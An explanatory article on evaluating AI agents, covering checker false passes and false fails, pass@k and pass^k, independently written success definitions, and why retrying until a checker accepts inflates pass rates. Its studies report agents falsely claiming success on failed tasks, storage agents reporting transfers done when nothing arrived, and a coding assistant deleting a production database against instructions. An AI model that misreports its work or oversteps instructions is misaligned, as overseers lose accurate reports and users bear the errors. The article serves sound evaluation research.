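# Measuring whether AI agents succeed: independent success criteria, audits of checkers, cost per success, recovery and escalation

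## Agents, checkers and the two ways a check can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to what they return. Agents fix software, fill in web forms, change flight bookings and answer customers. People who build or buy agents usually judge them by their success rate, the share of tasks they complete. A program or a second model, rather than a person, usually checks each attempt and accepts or rejects it. If the check is wrong, so are the success rate and anything calculated from it, such as the cost per completed task.

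A *run* is one complete attempt by an agent at one task; papers also call it a trial, a rollout or a trajectory. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies tools, keeps logs, limits the number of steps and starts the grading. The *checker* is the program, model or rubric that automatically accepts or rejects a run, and many papers call it a grader or a verifier. These terms are not yet standard. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the notice that accompanied its draft guidance, the US standards agency NIST was still asking the public in January 2026 which terms the field should standardise. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides the harness into an agent harness, which lets the model act, and an evaluation harness, which runs the tasks and grades them.

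Either way, the test measures a model together with its scaffold (the prompts, tools and control code around it). Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, treat the two as one agent, because changing the scaffold can change the success rate. In their results, the model Devstral-2 resolved 63.5% of a set of software issues with one scaffold and 34.9% of the same set with another.

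### Why an agent is harder to grade than an answer

Grading an answer means reading text, but an agent also changes files and records, and its closing message is only a claim about them. In Anthropic's example, an agent may report that a flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how runs of computer-using agents, which work through ordinary software interfaces, can look successful when an edit is left unsaved or an operation fails without a visible warning. The paper draws on three sources of evidence: the log of what the agent attempted, the screen the application displays, and the stored files or database, which hold the lasting changes. For a refund, these would be the agent's call to the payment tool, the confirmation page and the shop's ledger.

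Runs are also long and cost money. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models across nine benchmarks. A single run often used hundreds of thousands of tokens, the pieces of text that providers bill for. In the logs, Kapoor and colleagues found agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. In a live system, that mistake would have affected a real customer's account before any grading began.

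An agent's score also varies from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues put each agent through the same 500 tasks ten times, 60,000 runs in all, and the success rate of an unchanged agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the pass. It varied even at temperature 0, the setting that in theory makes a model's output deterministic. Scores on single tasks can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of professional work in business web applications, one model's score on one task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679, although the software started from an identical state each time. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts was run-to-run noise, unrelated to how the researchers had configured the agent.

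### What checkers look at

The three main kinds of checker are unit tests, end-state comparisons and model judges. Unit tests are small programs that run the agent's code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used them to grade solutions to 164 programming problems, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. An end-state comparison checks the final result, regardless of how the agent reached it. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent serves a simulated shop customer, and the benchmark then compares the database with the one correct final state. For one customer, the only permitted change is the return of a water bottle, and the agent must also have told her two sums of money. A model judge is a second language model that reads the record of a run, often with screenshots,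 and scores it. Many designs give the judge a rubric, which is a written list of requirements. Anthropic rates checks written in code as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when an agent finds a valid solution that nobody expected. Model judges handle varied solutions better, but their verdicts change from one day to another and need calibration against human judgments.

### False passes and false fails

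Suppose an online shop gives an agent 1,000 refund requests and one attempt at each. The agent handles 700 correctly according to an independent definition of success, meaning one that was neither derived from the checker nor tuned to it. The checker accepts 665 of those 700 successes and 135 of the 300 failures.

| | Truly succeeded | Truly failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checker accepts** | 665 | 135 (false passes) | 800 |
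| **Checker rejects** | 35 (false fails) | 165 | 200 |
| **Total** | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

A *false pass* is a run that the checker accepts but that failed by the independent definition. A *false fail* is a run that the checker rejects but that succeeded by that definition. The checker's *sensitivity* (s) is the share of truly successful runs that it accepts, here 665/700 = 0.95. Its *false-pass rate* (β) is the share of truly failed runs that it accepts, here 135/300 = 0.45.

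The shop's dashboard therefore shows a success rate of 80% when the true rate is 70%. This ten-point gap understates the number of wrong verdicts, which is 170, because the two kinds of error partly cancel. A checker with 100 errors of each kind would report the correct overall rate while misjudging one request in five.

It is easy to misread β, because it is a share of the failures. Among the 800 accepted requests, false passes make up only 17%, and this second figure depends on how good the agent is. Give the same checker a worse agent that handles 300 of the 1,000 requests correctly. It now accepts 285 good runs and 315 bad ones. The pass rate is 60%, twice the truth, and most of the accepted work is wrong, though s and β have not moved. (An evaluator who knows both rates can work backwards from the pass rate to the true one.)

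Real checkers of all three kinds make both errors. Unit tests let wrong code through when there are too few of them. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) expanded the tests for Chen and colleagues' 164 problems 80-fold, and the measured success of single attempts fell by up to 19.3%. Tests can also reject good work. Anthropic describes how a task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for the file in one particular place.

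End-state checks miss errors that leave no trace in the final state. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass their check after issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the opposite error, the rejection of successful runs, in the scripts that grade OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. A manual audit of every accepted run found no false passes. Among the rejected runs, two annotators judged 37 and 35 to be successes and agreed on 34 of them. Most of the wrong rejections involved tasks with several valid routes or ambiguous descriptions.

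*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured both error rates for model judges against human labels on 140 web runs. The WebVoyager benchmark's judge, running on GPT-4o, rejected 24% of the successes and accepted 45% of the failures, so the refund checker's β is realistic. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 mainly made the judge stricter, lowering the false-pass rate to 10% but raising the share of rejected successes to 44%. The paper's own judge, which selects screenshots separately for each item of its rubric, accepted only 1% of the failures but still rejected 32% of the successes.

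Some checkers can also decline to decide, which the table doesn't cover. Sun and colleagues let their verifier abstain when the evidence is insufficient. On a set of phone tasks, it decided 82% of runs, and they counted the rest as rejections. This adds no false passes but can lower sensitivity, so anyone comparing two checkers needs to know how each treats undecided runs.

### Success over repeated runs

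Because an agent's results vary between runs, evaluators use measures that cover more than one attempt. *pass@1* is the probability that a single run succeeds, averaged over tasks. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, which suits work where someone can pick out a successful attempt. *pass^k* ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k runs succeed. Yao and colleagues proposed it for jobs like customer service, where people need the agent to be right every time.

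To estimate them for one task, run it n times, with n at least as large as k, and count the successes, c. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. Then:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

In the upper formula, the fraction is the share of possible selections of k runs that contain only failures, and in the lower one it is the share that contain only successes. Averaging over tasks gives the benchmark's figure.

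If the agent attempts one refund request five times and gets it right three times, pass@1 is 3/5 = 0.6. For k = 2, the five runs form ten pairs. One pair consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Three pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 3/10 = 0.3. Calculating pass@2 from pass@1 as 1 − (1 − 0.6)² gives 0.84 instead. Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. Its estimate is too low on average because it in effect includes pairs in which both members are the same run.

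Another shortcut is to raise a benchmark's average success rate to the power k to get pass^k, which is correct only for a single task or for tasks that are all equally hard. Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and so passes three runs in a row with probability 0.75³, about 42%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so agents with the same average can have a different pass^k. Suppose an agent gets 700 of 1,000 refund requests right, with one run per request. If every request had a 70% chance of success in each run, pass^3 would be 34%. If the agent always got the same 700 right and the same 300 wrong, pass^3 would be 70%, and it would take repeated runs to find out which is the case.

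Measured values fall between the extremes. Bjarnason and colleagues report a coding agent with a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every issue were equally difficult for the agent, its pass@5 would be about 88% and its pass^5 less than 1%, so it solves some issues dependably, fails others almost always, and sometimes solves the rest. Newer models still don't solve every task reliably. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), the strongest baseline agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, solved 74.6% of a set of telecom support tasks in all three runs.

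In practice, c counts the runs that the checker accepted, so these measures also include false passes, and pass@k gives them more chances to occur. If an agent gets a refund request wrong every time, and the refund checker's errors are independent from run to run, the chance that the checker accepts at least one of five wrong runs is 1 − 0.55⁵, or about 95%. The checker probably repeats its errors on the same task, which would reduce the effect. Still, the enlarged test set in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* lowered pass@100 by up to 28.9%, a bigger drop than for single attempts.

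### What a single success rate leaves open

An 80% pass rate doesn't show whether the verdicts behind it are right or how much each success costs. Kapoor and colleagues found two models that both scored 30% on a benchmark of scientific data analysis, but one was about five times cheaper than the other.

A success rate also doesn't show what happens after an error. If the payment service times out halfway through a refund, the agent may check the ledger and try again, give up, or pay the customer twice. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an average success rate counts a harmless formatting error the same as the deletion of files. They cite a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a production database against instructions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists recoverability among the properties to evaluate in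 any system that acts on its environment.

The shop also needs to know whether the agent hands staff the requests it would otherwise get wrong, and whether it does so before any money is transferred. Handing over every awkward request saves the staff little work, but if the agent never hands any over, customers are left with its mistakes.

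## Defining success separately from the checker

The refund example took the agent's 700 true successes as given. Before the shop can count them, someone has to write down what a correctly handled refund is. A definition copied from the checker would always agree with it, so comparing the two couldn't reveal the checker's mistakes.

### Four tests of independence

Independence is a matter of degree. Four questions help to judge how much of it a definition of success has:

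1. Who wrote it?
2. What evidence decides whether a run meets it?
3. When did its author settle it?
4. Has anyone tuned the agent or the checker on it?

Neither the agent nor the checker should write the success criterion, and a person who writes it should not merely describe what the checker happens to test. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, borrow the form of a service-level agreement, a contract that states what a service must deliver and how to measure it. An operator, either a person or a control program, fills in the required result and a deadline before the agent receives the task, so the agent never writes the condition it has to meet. Letting a model write the criterion is also risky, since Rosset and colleagues found that model-written rubrics often contain requirements the task never mentioned. One task was to find a concert on Eventbrite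 and songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric also required ticket prices and links, and it failed a run that the corrected rubric passed.

The evidence should come from outside the agent's account of its work. In Orzechowski and colleagues' design, a separate program reads the state of the service directly, and its readings never enter the agent's context. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026) use agents to repair, tune and build simulation models of power converters and to study electrical grids. They keep three records of every run, none of which can replace another: the log of what the model proposed, the tool's record of what it executed, and an independent recomputation of the result. For a refund, the log might show one request to pay $48, while the payment tool's record shows two executions after an automatic retry and the ledger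 shows $96 paid out. Recomputing from full recordings also guards against misleading summary figures. In one converter model, a distortion measure based only on whole-number harmonics was a few percent, but the full spectrum gave about 41%.

A definition of success written after the run tends to fit what the agent did. When Rosset and colleagues let a single model call write a rubric and score the run with it, the criteria shifted towards what the agent had done, so they now generate the rubric from the task alone. Li and colleagues fix their tasks, criteria and tolerances before each batch and don't revise them after seeing a result.

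A developer who adjusts a checker until it matches a set of human labels can no longer use those labels to test it. For the same reason, Li and colleagues test each submission, where possible, under operating conditions that the agent never sees. Agents can still be told the goal. Orzechowski and colleagues told one group of agents the exact target, condition and deadline, and the number of missed tasks fell from 23 of 56 to 8 of 56. The agents still reported six of those eight tasks as complete, so knowing the definition improved their work but did not make their reports reliable.

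### From the agent's word to the later outcome

The table lists six common standards, roughly from least to most independent. It has no column for tuning because tuning depends on how a standard has been used. Any of the six loses independence once developers optimise an agent or a checker against it.

| Standard | Who decides what counts | Evidence | When the criteria are settled |
|---|---|---|---|
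| The agent's own claim | The agent | Its own context | During the run |
| A model judge reading the transcript | The prompt's author and the judging model | The record of the run | Before the run, but open to the judge's interpretation |
| Checks generated from the reference answer | The author of that answer | Files or data, compared with one solution | Before the run |
| Separately written hidden tests or end-state checks | Someone working from the requirements | Behaviour of the result, or stored data | Before the run |
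| Acceptance by an expert | The expert | The finished work | Partly on seeing the work |
| The later outcome in use | Users and the people responsible for the service | What happens afterwards | Ideally before the run |

**The agent's claim.** *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the final database in 9,876 customer-service runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agents falsely claimed success in 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs. At the retail rate, a shop that believed its refund agent would accept about 141 of the 300 failures, slightly more than the 135 that its checker accepts. The agent's claim is still of some use, since agents admitted 28% of the retail failures. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, agents falsely claimed success in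 only 3% of the failed runs.

Orzechowski and colleagues show that an agent can check its work and still wrongly report success. On a live network of storage sites, where changes take time to spread, they had seven models each try eight times to copy a file to another site and confirm its arrival within 30 seconds. Of the 56 transfers, 23 missed the deadline, and the agents reported 21 of these as done. In 20 of those 21 cases, the agent had checked something first. In five, it assumed the data had arrived because the transfer job had been submitted successfully, though the target site still held zero bytes. In four, it read the total size of the parent directory instead of the file's size. In six, it found nothing at the target and reported success anyway. A refund agent can easily mistake a submitted request for a completed one, because a payment tool may confirm that it has accepted a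 request before any money reaches the customer.

A model judge that reads the transcript can detect a rude reply, which no database records. It can't determine whether a refund exists unless the transcript contains a reliable reading of the ledger. Advani tested how well five judge models separate false claims of success from real successes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. None exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification. Confident closing language raised the scores the judges gave, whether or not the agent had succeeded.

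In the storage study, the judge made the opposite error. It accepted none of the 23 missed transfers, but it also did not accept 20 of the 33 completed ones. On a second task, which was to delete a file from every site, it accepted none of the 56 runs, although 40 had succeeded.

Writing the definition into the judge's prompt doesn't guarantee that the judge applies it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of the grading criteria for 1,000 health conversations and left the answers unchanged. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8% did in the pairs with Gemma and 32.2% in those with LLaMA. Faulty reversals may explain part of this, because a small model wrote the reversed criteria, despite a manual check. Agreement between judges is also no substitute for agreement with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying a rubric without human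 labels made the judges agree more with each other but not with people.

An agent's confident wording doesn't affect checks against a reference answer, but these checks equate success with one author's solution, including any errors in it. Anthropic reports that in a τ²-bench airline task, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and arranged a better booking for the customer, which the test counted as a failure. Whether that was a success depends on whether the airline would honour the loophole, which a comparison with the reference answer can't determine.

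**Hidden tests and end-state checks.** A check written separately from the requirements can accept any route to the right result, but it misses whatever its author left out. The storage study's transfer check compares byte counts, so a corrupted copy of the right length would pass. In Li and colleagues' grid studies, agents made five submissions after measuring a failing case themselves. For three of the five, the hidden cases didn't include the failing condition, so the failure appeared in the agent's log but not in the hidden test results.

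The timing of a check also affects its result. A single check of the storage service when the agent reported completion accepted 9 of 16 failed deletions. The transcript judge accepted none of them, so a more independent standard doesn't always let fewer failures through. Watching the service until the deadline produced no errors in the comparison, but only because Orzechowski and colleagues used that method as their reference.

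The breaches of procedure that end-state checks miss may be common. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found them in 27% to 78% of the successes reported on τ-bench. Their method relies partly on model judges, so the figures share some of the weaknesses described above.

**Expert acceptance.** An expert can object to a fault that nobody thought to write down, and software maintainers do reject code that passes its tests. But experts are expensive and don't always agree. In one of Rosset and colleagues' datasets, two annotators working independently agreed on the outcome of about 80% of the runs.

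For a refund, the **later outcome** would be the customer's bank statement, a repeat complaint or an accountant's correction at the end of the month. It is the closest measure of what the shop cares about, but it arrives late. Anthropic notes that monitoring a live system finds problems only after they reach users, and that user feedback is sparse and skewed towards severe cases. A customer who receives money she wasn't entitled to is unlikely to report it.

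### A definition for one refund request

Suppose a customer asks to return a $48 kettle that arrived 12 days ago in the same order as a toaster. The shop accepts returns within 30 days and refunds the original card. Before the agent sees the request, the shop's head of customer service and its accountant, neither of whom has worked on the checker, write the following:

| Part | What must be true | Where to look |
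|---|---|---|
| Required end state | Within five working days, exactly one refund of $48.00 has settled on the card that paid for the order | The payment provider's ledger |
| Forbidden side effects | No other payment or credit; no change to the toaster, the customer's details or anyone else's account | The ledger and shop database, compared with a copy from before the run |
| What the agent must tell the customer | The amount, the card and the latest date of arrival, with no false statement | The messages as sent |
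| If the shop should refuse | No money or credit has moved, the order is unchanged, and the agent has told the customer which rule applies and how to ask a person for a review | All of the above |

A run succeeds only if it meets every part of the success definition that applies to it. If nobody can read the ledger, the run stays undecided. Orzechowski and colleagues also never count a failed reading as proof of success.

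The last row would apply if the kettle had arrived 45 days ago. The agent should then refuse the refund, and granting it would be a failure even if it pleased the customer and was properly recorded in the ledger. Without this row, the shop might count every refusal as a failure and push developers towards an agent that refunds everybody. Anthropic similarly advises testing cases where a behaviour should occur as well as cases where it shouldn't.

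Anthropic's example of checks for a refund requires a resolved ticket, a refund with the status "processed", an identity check, an amount of no more than $100, a confirmation and at most ten turns of conversation. A model judge also checks for empathy and a clear explanation. Anthropic offers the list to show the range of possible graders. As a definition of success for the kettle case, it would be too loose in some places, because a $98 refund would satisfy the limit and "processed" might mean only "submitted". It would be too strict in others, because a correct refusal would fail, as would a perfect refund that took eleven turns.

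The success rate depends on which parts the definition of success includes. Suppose the shop's agent fails 300 of 1,000 requests under the full definition, a success rate of 70%. In 150 of those failures the end state was wrong, in 40 there was a forbidden side effect, in 50 the agent paid when it should have refused, and in 60 the only fault was in what it told the customer. If the shop drops the requirement about messages, the success rate rises to 76%. If it also counts the 50 wrongly approved refunds as successes, the rate rises to 81%. The agent's behaviour is the same in all three cases, so a "true" success rate means little without its definition.

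### Process, outcome and blocked tasks

An agent can do everything right and the customer may still not get their money because the payment service is down. Rosset and colleagues' checker, the Universal Verifier, handles such cases by giving two verdicts on each run. The process score is the share of applicable rubric points the agent earned, which reflects how well it acted in the circumstances. The outcome is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

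If a website demands a login that the agent doesn't have, and the agent clearly reports this, it gets full credit for process but the outcome is a failure. If the agent finds another source and delivers the correct result, the outcome is a success. The verifier drops criteria whose conditions never arise, such as buying ordinary blueberries only if the organic ones have sold out. It ignores trivial differences, such as rounding $5.95 to $6, but penalizes unrequested actions with lasting effects. For example, one agent was asked only to compare shipping options for a car part, but it put the part in the shopping cart.

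Underspecified tasks are harder to classify. Rosset and colleagues count the outcome as a success if the agent asks the user for the missing information, and as a failure if it guesses wrong about what the user meant. Counting a question as a success seems a little inconsistent with how they treat login walls, since in both cases the user doesn't yet have what she asked for. A shop could instead keep the run open until the customer replies, then judge the refund that follows.

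Scoring process and outcome separately has a large effect on reported results. For 597 runs of a GPT-5 agent on WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, the Universal Verifier measured process success at 63.5% and outcome success at 39.9%. The shop would use the outcome score to find out how many customers got their money, and the process score to decide whether to repair the agent or the payment service.

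The verifier's false-pass rate of 1% is weak evidence of its accuracy, because Rosset and colleagues had refined the verifier through a long series of experiments on the same 140 runs. On a second set of 106 runs, labelled by outside annotators, the verifier accepted 8% of the failures and rejected 31% of the successes. However, those labels were not fully independent of the verifier, since the annotators settled them after seeing its verdict and reasoning.

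The annotators had also judged the runs blind. Against the blind labels, the verifier accepted 5% of the failures but rejected 62% of the successes. When the annotators then saw its reasoning, they changed 34 of their individual judgments on outcomes, 31 of them from success to failure. Some of these changes were clearly corrections. One annotator had given credit to a run in which the agent found a list of maps but never passed it on to the user. Other changes may have been deference to the verifier, and we can't tell from the figures how many were. The false-pass rate is low either way, but the share of good runs that the verifier rejects could be anywhere from about a third to well over half.

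### When the definition is wrong or vague

One objection to an independent definition of success is that it is only another opinion, and possibly a worse one than the checker's. The people who write these definitions do make mistakes, and the agents' work in Li and colleagues' thirteen grid studies exposed several. In one task, the agents had to determine how long a fault can last before generators fall out of step with each other. The definition didn't allow for the possibility that the limit might not be a single threshold. The researchers made the wording more precise, and the results did not change. In another task, on voltage control, a cloud-hosted model constructed a case within the stated conditions in which its own submitted settings broke a requirement, even though those settings had passed every hidden test.

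Li and colleagues let that pass stand and revised the task for later use. Their rule leaves a known false pass in the results, but it prevents evaluators from changing individual verdicts when they can already see which agent would benefit. The researchers found the errors because they had separate results to compare. When an agent's result conflicts with the definition of success, either may be wrong, so evaluators should check both.

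People may also not know what they want until they see some results. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade a language model's outputs using a tool that suggested criteria. The participants refined their criteria as they graded and went back to change earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues called this *criteria drift* and concluded that nobody can settle criteria completely before judging outputs. The study was small and didn't involve agents working over many steps, but the same could easily happen with refunds. The shop's accountant may not think about customers who paid partly by gift card until an agent has to divide a refund between card and voucher.

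This finding seems to conflict with the requirement to settle the definition before the run, and it does rule out writing a definition without trying it on any runs and then never revising it. A workable compromise is to draft the definition, have experts grade some pilot runs with it, revise it, and then freeze it and apply it to new runs. If evaluators revise it later, they label the result a new version and regrade every run they want to compare, whichever agent produced it.

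Standards can also shift without anyone rewriting the definition. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) collected human ratings of AI-generated ideas in two waves and used control ideas to measure how far the raters' standards had shifted between them. The shop could similarly mix a few old refund cases into each new round of grading.

Anthropic's test of a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The shop can measure how vague its definition is by having two members of staff separately apply it to all 1,000 requests. Suppose both accept 680, both reject 280, and they disagree about 40. The success rate is then between 68% and 72%, depending on how the shop settles the disputes. If a third colleague accepts 20 of the 40, the total is again 700. Running the agent on more requests won't narrow that four-point range, but adding a sentence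 about gift cards to the definition might, if most of the disputes concern them.

Some choices remain even when the wording is clear. Orzechowski and colleagues rescored their 56 file transfers with different deadlines. None had succeeded within 10 seconds, 15 had within 20 seconds, 33 within 30 and 36 within 40, so the deadline alone moves the success rate from zero to 64%. The right deadline depends on when somebody needs the file, which no amount of data on the transfers can show. Checkers also contain such choices, usually in code that few people read. If the shop writes down "five working days", its staff can at least debate the number before they know which agent benefits from it.

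## Why a system cannot be judged through its own checker

The shop's managers can't tell from the checker's pass rate how many refunds were right, even if they prefer to watch it because a written definition of success takes staff time to apply. This is because the pass rate depends on three unknowns: the chance p that a run truly succeeds, the checker's sensitivity s and its false-pass rate β. The refund checker's 80% pass rate is consistent with p = 0.7, s = 0.95 and β = 0.45. It is equally consistent with an agent that succeeds 80% of the time under a perfect checker, or one that succeeds half the time under a checker that accepts every success and 60% of the failures.

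### How much an acceptance is worth

A run succeeds and passes the check with probability ps. It fails and still passes with probability (1 − p)β. Adding the two gives the pass rate, so:

share of accepted runs that are correct = ps / (ps + (1 − p)β)

For the refund agent, this is 0.665/0.8, or 83%. The formula is easier to use as odds. The odds that an accepted run is correct are p/(1 − p) multiplied by s/β. For the refund checker, s/β is about 2.1, so an acceptance roughly doubles the odds that a run is correct, however good the agent is. If s and β were equal, an acceptance would give no information about whether the run was correct.

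Doubling the odds helps little when the agent rarely succeeds. If it gets only one in ten hard refunds right, the checker's acceptance raises the odds that a refund is correct from 1:9 to 2.1:9, so only 19% of the accepted refunds are correct. A checker that accepted every good refund (s = 1) would raise this to just under 20%. For 95% of the accepted refunds to be correct, β would have to fall from 45% to below 0.6%.

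Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, give counts that allow the same calculation on real runs. They ran six models on sixteen retail tasks from τ²-bench, varied the support around the model, and recorded true success, as measured by the benchmark's own end-state check, separately from the checker's verdict. The checker was the agent's own model, which reread at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and could not access the database.

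Of the 229 runs with this checker, 92 succeeded and 137 failed. The checker rejected 16 of the successes and 83 of the failures. In six other failures the agent never treated the task as finished, which leaves 48 false passes. If we count every success the checker didn't reject as accepted, s is 0.83, β is 0.35, and 61% of the accepted runs were correct. Without the checker, 41% would have been correct. So even a checker with this little information is useful when it is run once, on finished work.

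It does not make the agent any better, though, and a single success rate would hide what it does:

| Support around the model | True success | False passes, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 37.9% | 58.3% |
| A prewritten plan for each task | 48.1% | 50.2% |
| The checker alone | 40.2% | 21.0% |
| Plan, checker and other aids together | 35.9% | 18.3% |

The rows come from unequal sets of runs, so small differences between them mean little. In a more controlled experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared each plan with shuffled text of the same length. The plans raised true success by 7.2 percentage points (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4). The checker can't raise true success because it runs after the agent has finished. Nearly all of its effect was on false passes, which its rejections cut from 57.2% to 21.0% of runs.

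Whether the shop should buy plans or a checker depends on how much harm a false pass does. By the rates in the table, and ignoring running costs, the checker is worth more if a false pass does more than about a quarter as much harm as a success does good. This counts the 16 successes that the checker rejected, as Zhang and colleagues do. If a rejected refund is worth nothing to the customer, the threshold rises to about half.

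The values of s and β are also specific to one kind of work. In a small pilot on airline tasks, the same type of checker again rejected 61% of the failures, but it rejected 7 of the 17 successes (41%), compared with 17% in retail.

### Retrying until the checker accepts

Many systems let the agent try again whenever the checker rejects a run. For one of the awkward refunds with p = 0.1, the checker accepts each attempt with probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.5, so the chance that it accepts one within five tries is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The share of accepted refunds that are right is 19%, the same as with a single try.

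To see why, let a be the chance that the checker accepts an attempt. The agent reaches attempt k only if the checker has rejected the previous k − 1, which happens with probability (1 − a)^(k−1). Attempt k is then accepted and right with probability (1 − a)^(k−1) × ps, and accepted and wrong with probability (1 − a)^(k−1) × (1 − p)β. The shared factor cancels in the ratio of the two, so an attempt accepted on the fifth try is as likely to be right as one accepted on the first. Five tries raise the chance of delivering a correct refund from 9.5% to 18% and the chance of delivering a wrong one from 40.5% to 78%.

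This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the checker's errors are too. Real checkers tend to miss the same thing every time. Suppose the refund checker doesn't check gift-card balances, so it accepts every wrong result on the 45% of awkward requests that involve a gift card and rejects every wrong result on the rest. β is still 0.45 on first attempts.

On the gift-card requests, the checker accepts almost every first attempt, so the agent seldom retries, and fewer than 10% of the accepted refunds are right. On the other requests, every accepted refund is right, but the agent produces one within five tries only 39% of the time. Across both kinds of request, allowing five tries raises the share of accepted refunds that are right from 19% to 39%, and unlimited tries would raise it to 59%. Retrying helps only on the requests where the checker was already reliable. The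 gift-card requests have the highest pass rate even though few of their accepted refunds are right. Retrying helps even less if the agent repeats its mistakes.

A further assumption is that a rejected attempt has no lasting effects. Zhang and colleagues point out that a check at the end of a run may come after the agent has issued refunds or cancelled orders. Retrying is safe on a test copy of a shop's database, but in the live system a second attempt may refund the customer twice.

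In 2024, some researchers hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by producing answers until one passed the tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on two sets of programming problems, including Chen and colleagues' 164. They used the original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to determine whether the accepted solutions were right. The weaker the model, the smaller the share of its accepted solutions that were right. For several models, this share was lower than the single-attempt success rate of GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, so no number of retries could let them match it.

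Most of the effect came from problems whose tests were poor, much like the gift-card requests. One problem asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also rounded every number down to a whole number, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Resampling would not make those tests catch the error.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of false passes among accepted solutions grew with the number of attempts. The share can grow because the factor cancels only for tasks of equal difficulty. In a mixed batch, the agent completes the easy tasks early, so the hard ones remain for later attempts.

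The refund requests show how this works. Suppose 750 of the 1,000 are easy, with a 90% chance of success per attempt, and 250 are awkward, with a 10% chance. The agent again gets 700 right on the first attempt. With independent errors, the expected results are:

| Attempt | Requests tried | Accepted | Accepted and right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 665 (83%) |
| 2 | 200 | 130 | 76 (58%) |
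| 3 | 70 | 38 | 12 (32%) |

After five attempts, the shop's pass rate is 99%, but only 76% of the requests have ended in a correct refund.

It can therefore be better to limit the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct solution a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each false pass, and treated computing as free. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero.

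The false-pass share rose steeply for some models and slowly for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They tested only short programs and assumed that the checker never rejects a correct one. Retrying works as its advocates hoped when β is zero, as it is for a checker of formal mathematical proofs.

### What the checker's own figures leave out

Retrying exploits a checker's errors within one task. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies a *cascade*, in which a cheap model answers every question, a checker accepts or rejects each answer, and a more expensive model replaces the rejected ones. The operator can then train the cheap model on the replacements, in the hope that the checker will reject fewer answers each round and costs will fall.

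To compare the checker's verdicts with the truth, the researchers used mathematics problems and hid the answer key from the checker. The checker saw the problem and the cheap model's working, and judged whether the solution was right. The researchers used the key only to measure errors, not to decide which answers went to the expensive model or into training. The cheap models were six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The checkers were OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, gpt-4.1 and gpt-5-mini.

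In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model answered school-level word problems and gpt-4o-mini checked the answers. According to the checker, about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong, but comparison with the answer key showed that between 14% and 32% were wrong. The checker's figure stayed the same from round to round even though training on the replacement answers had made the 7-billion-parameter model worse.

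The figure is low partly because a checker run again on an answer it has already accepted will return the same verdict, so it can report errors only among the expensive model's replacements. If the shop rechecked its 800 accepted refunds this way, it would find no errors, although 135 of them are wrong. Handing the rejected requests to staff would not reveal these errors either, because staff would not see the accepted refunds. Rajput and colleagues recommend regularly labelling a small sample of delivered answers against the truth.

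This was a single training run, so another might follow a different path from 14% to 32%. But a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and the study's comparisons between models involved no training.

### Better agents, cheaper checkers

One of those comparisons kept gpt-4o-mini as the checker and varied the size of the model it checked. β rose from 0.12 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the 14-billion-parameter model, though the differences above 7 billion parameters were within sampling error. Rajput and colleagues attribute the rise to more capable models making subtler mistakes, which are harder for the same checker to catch.

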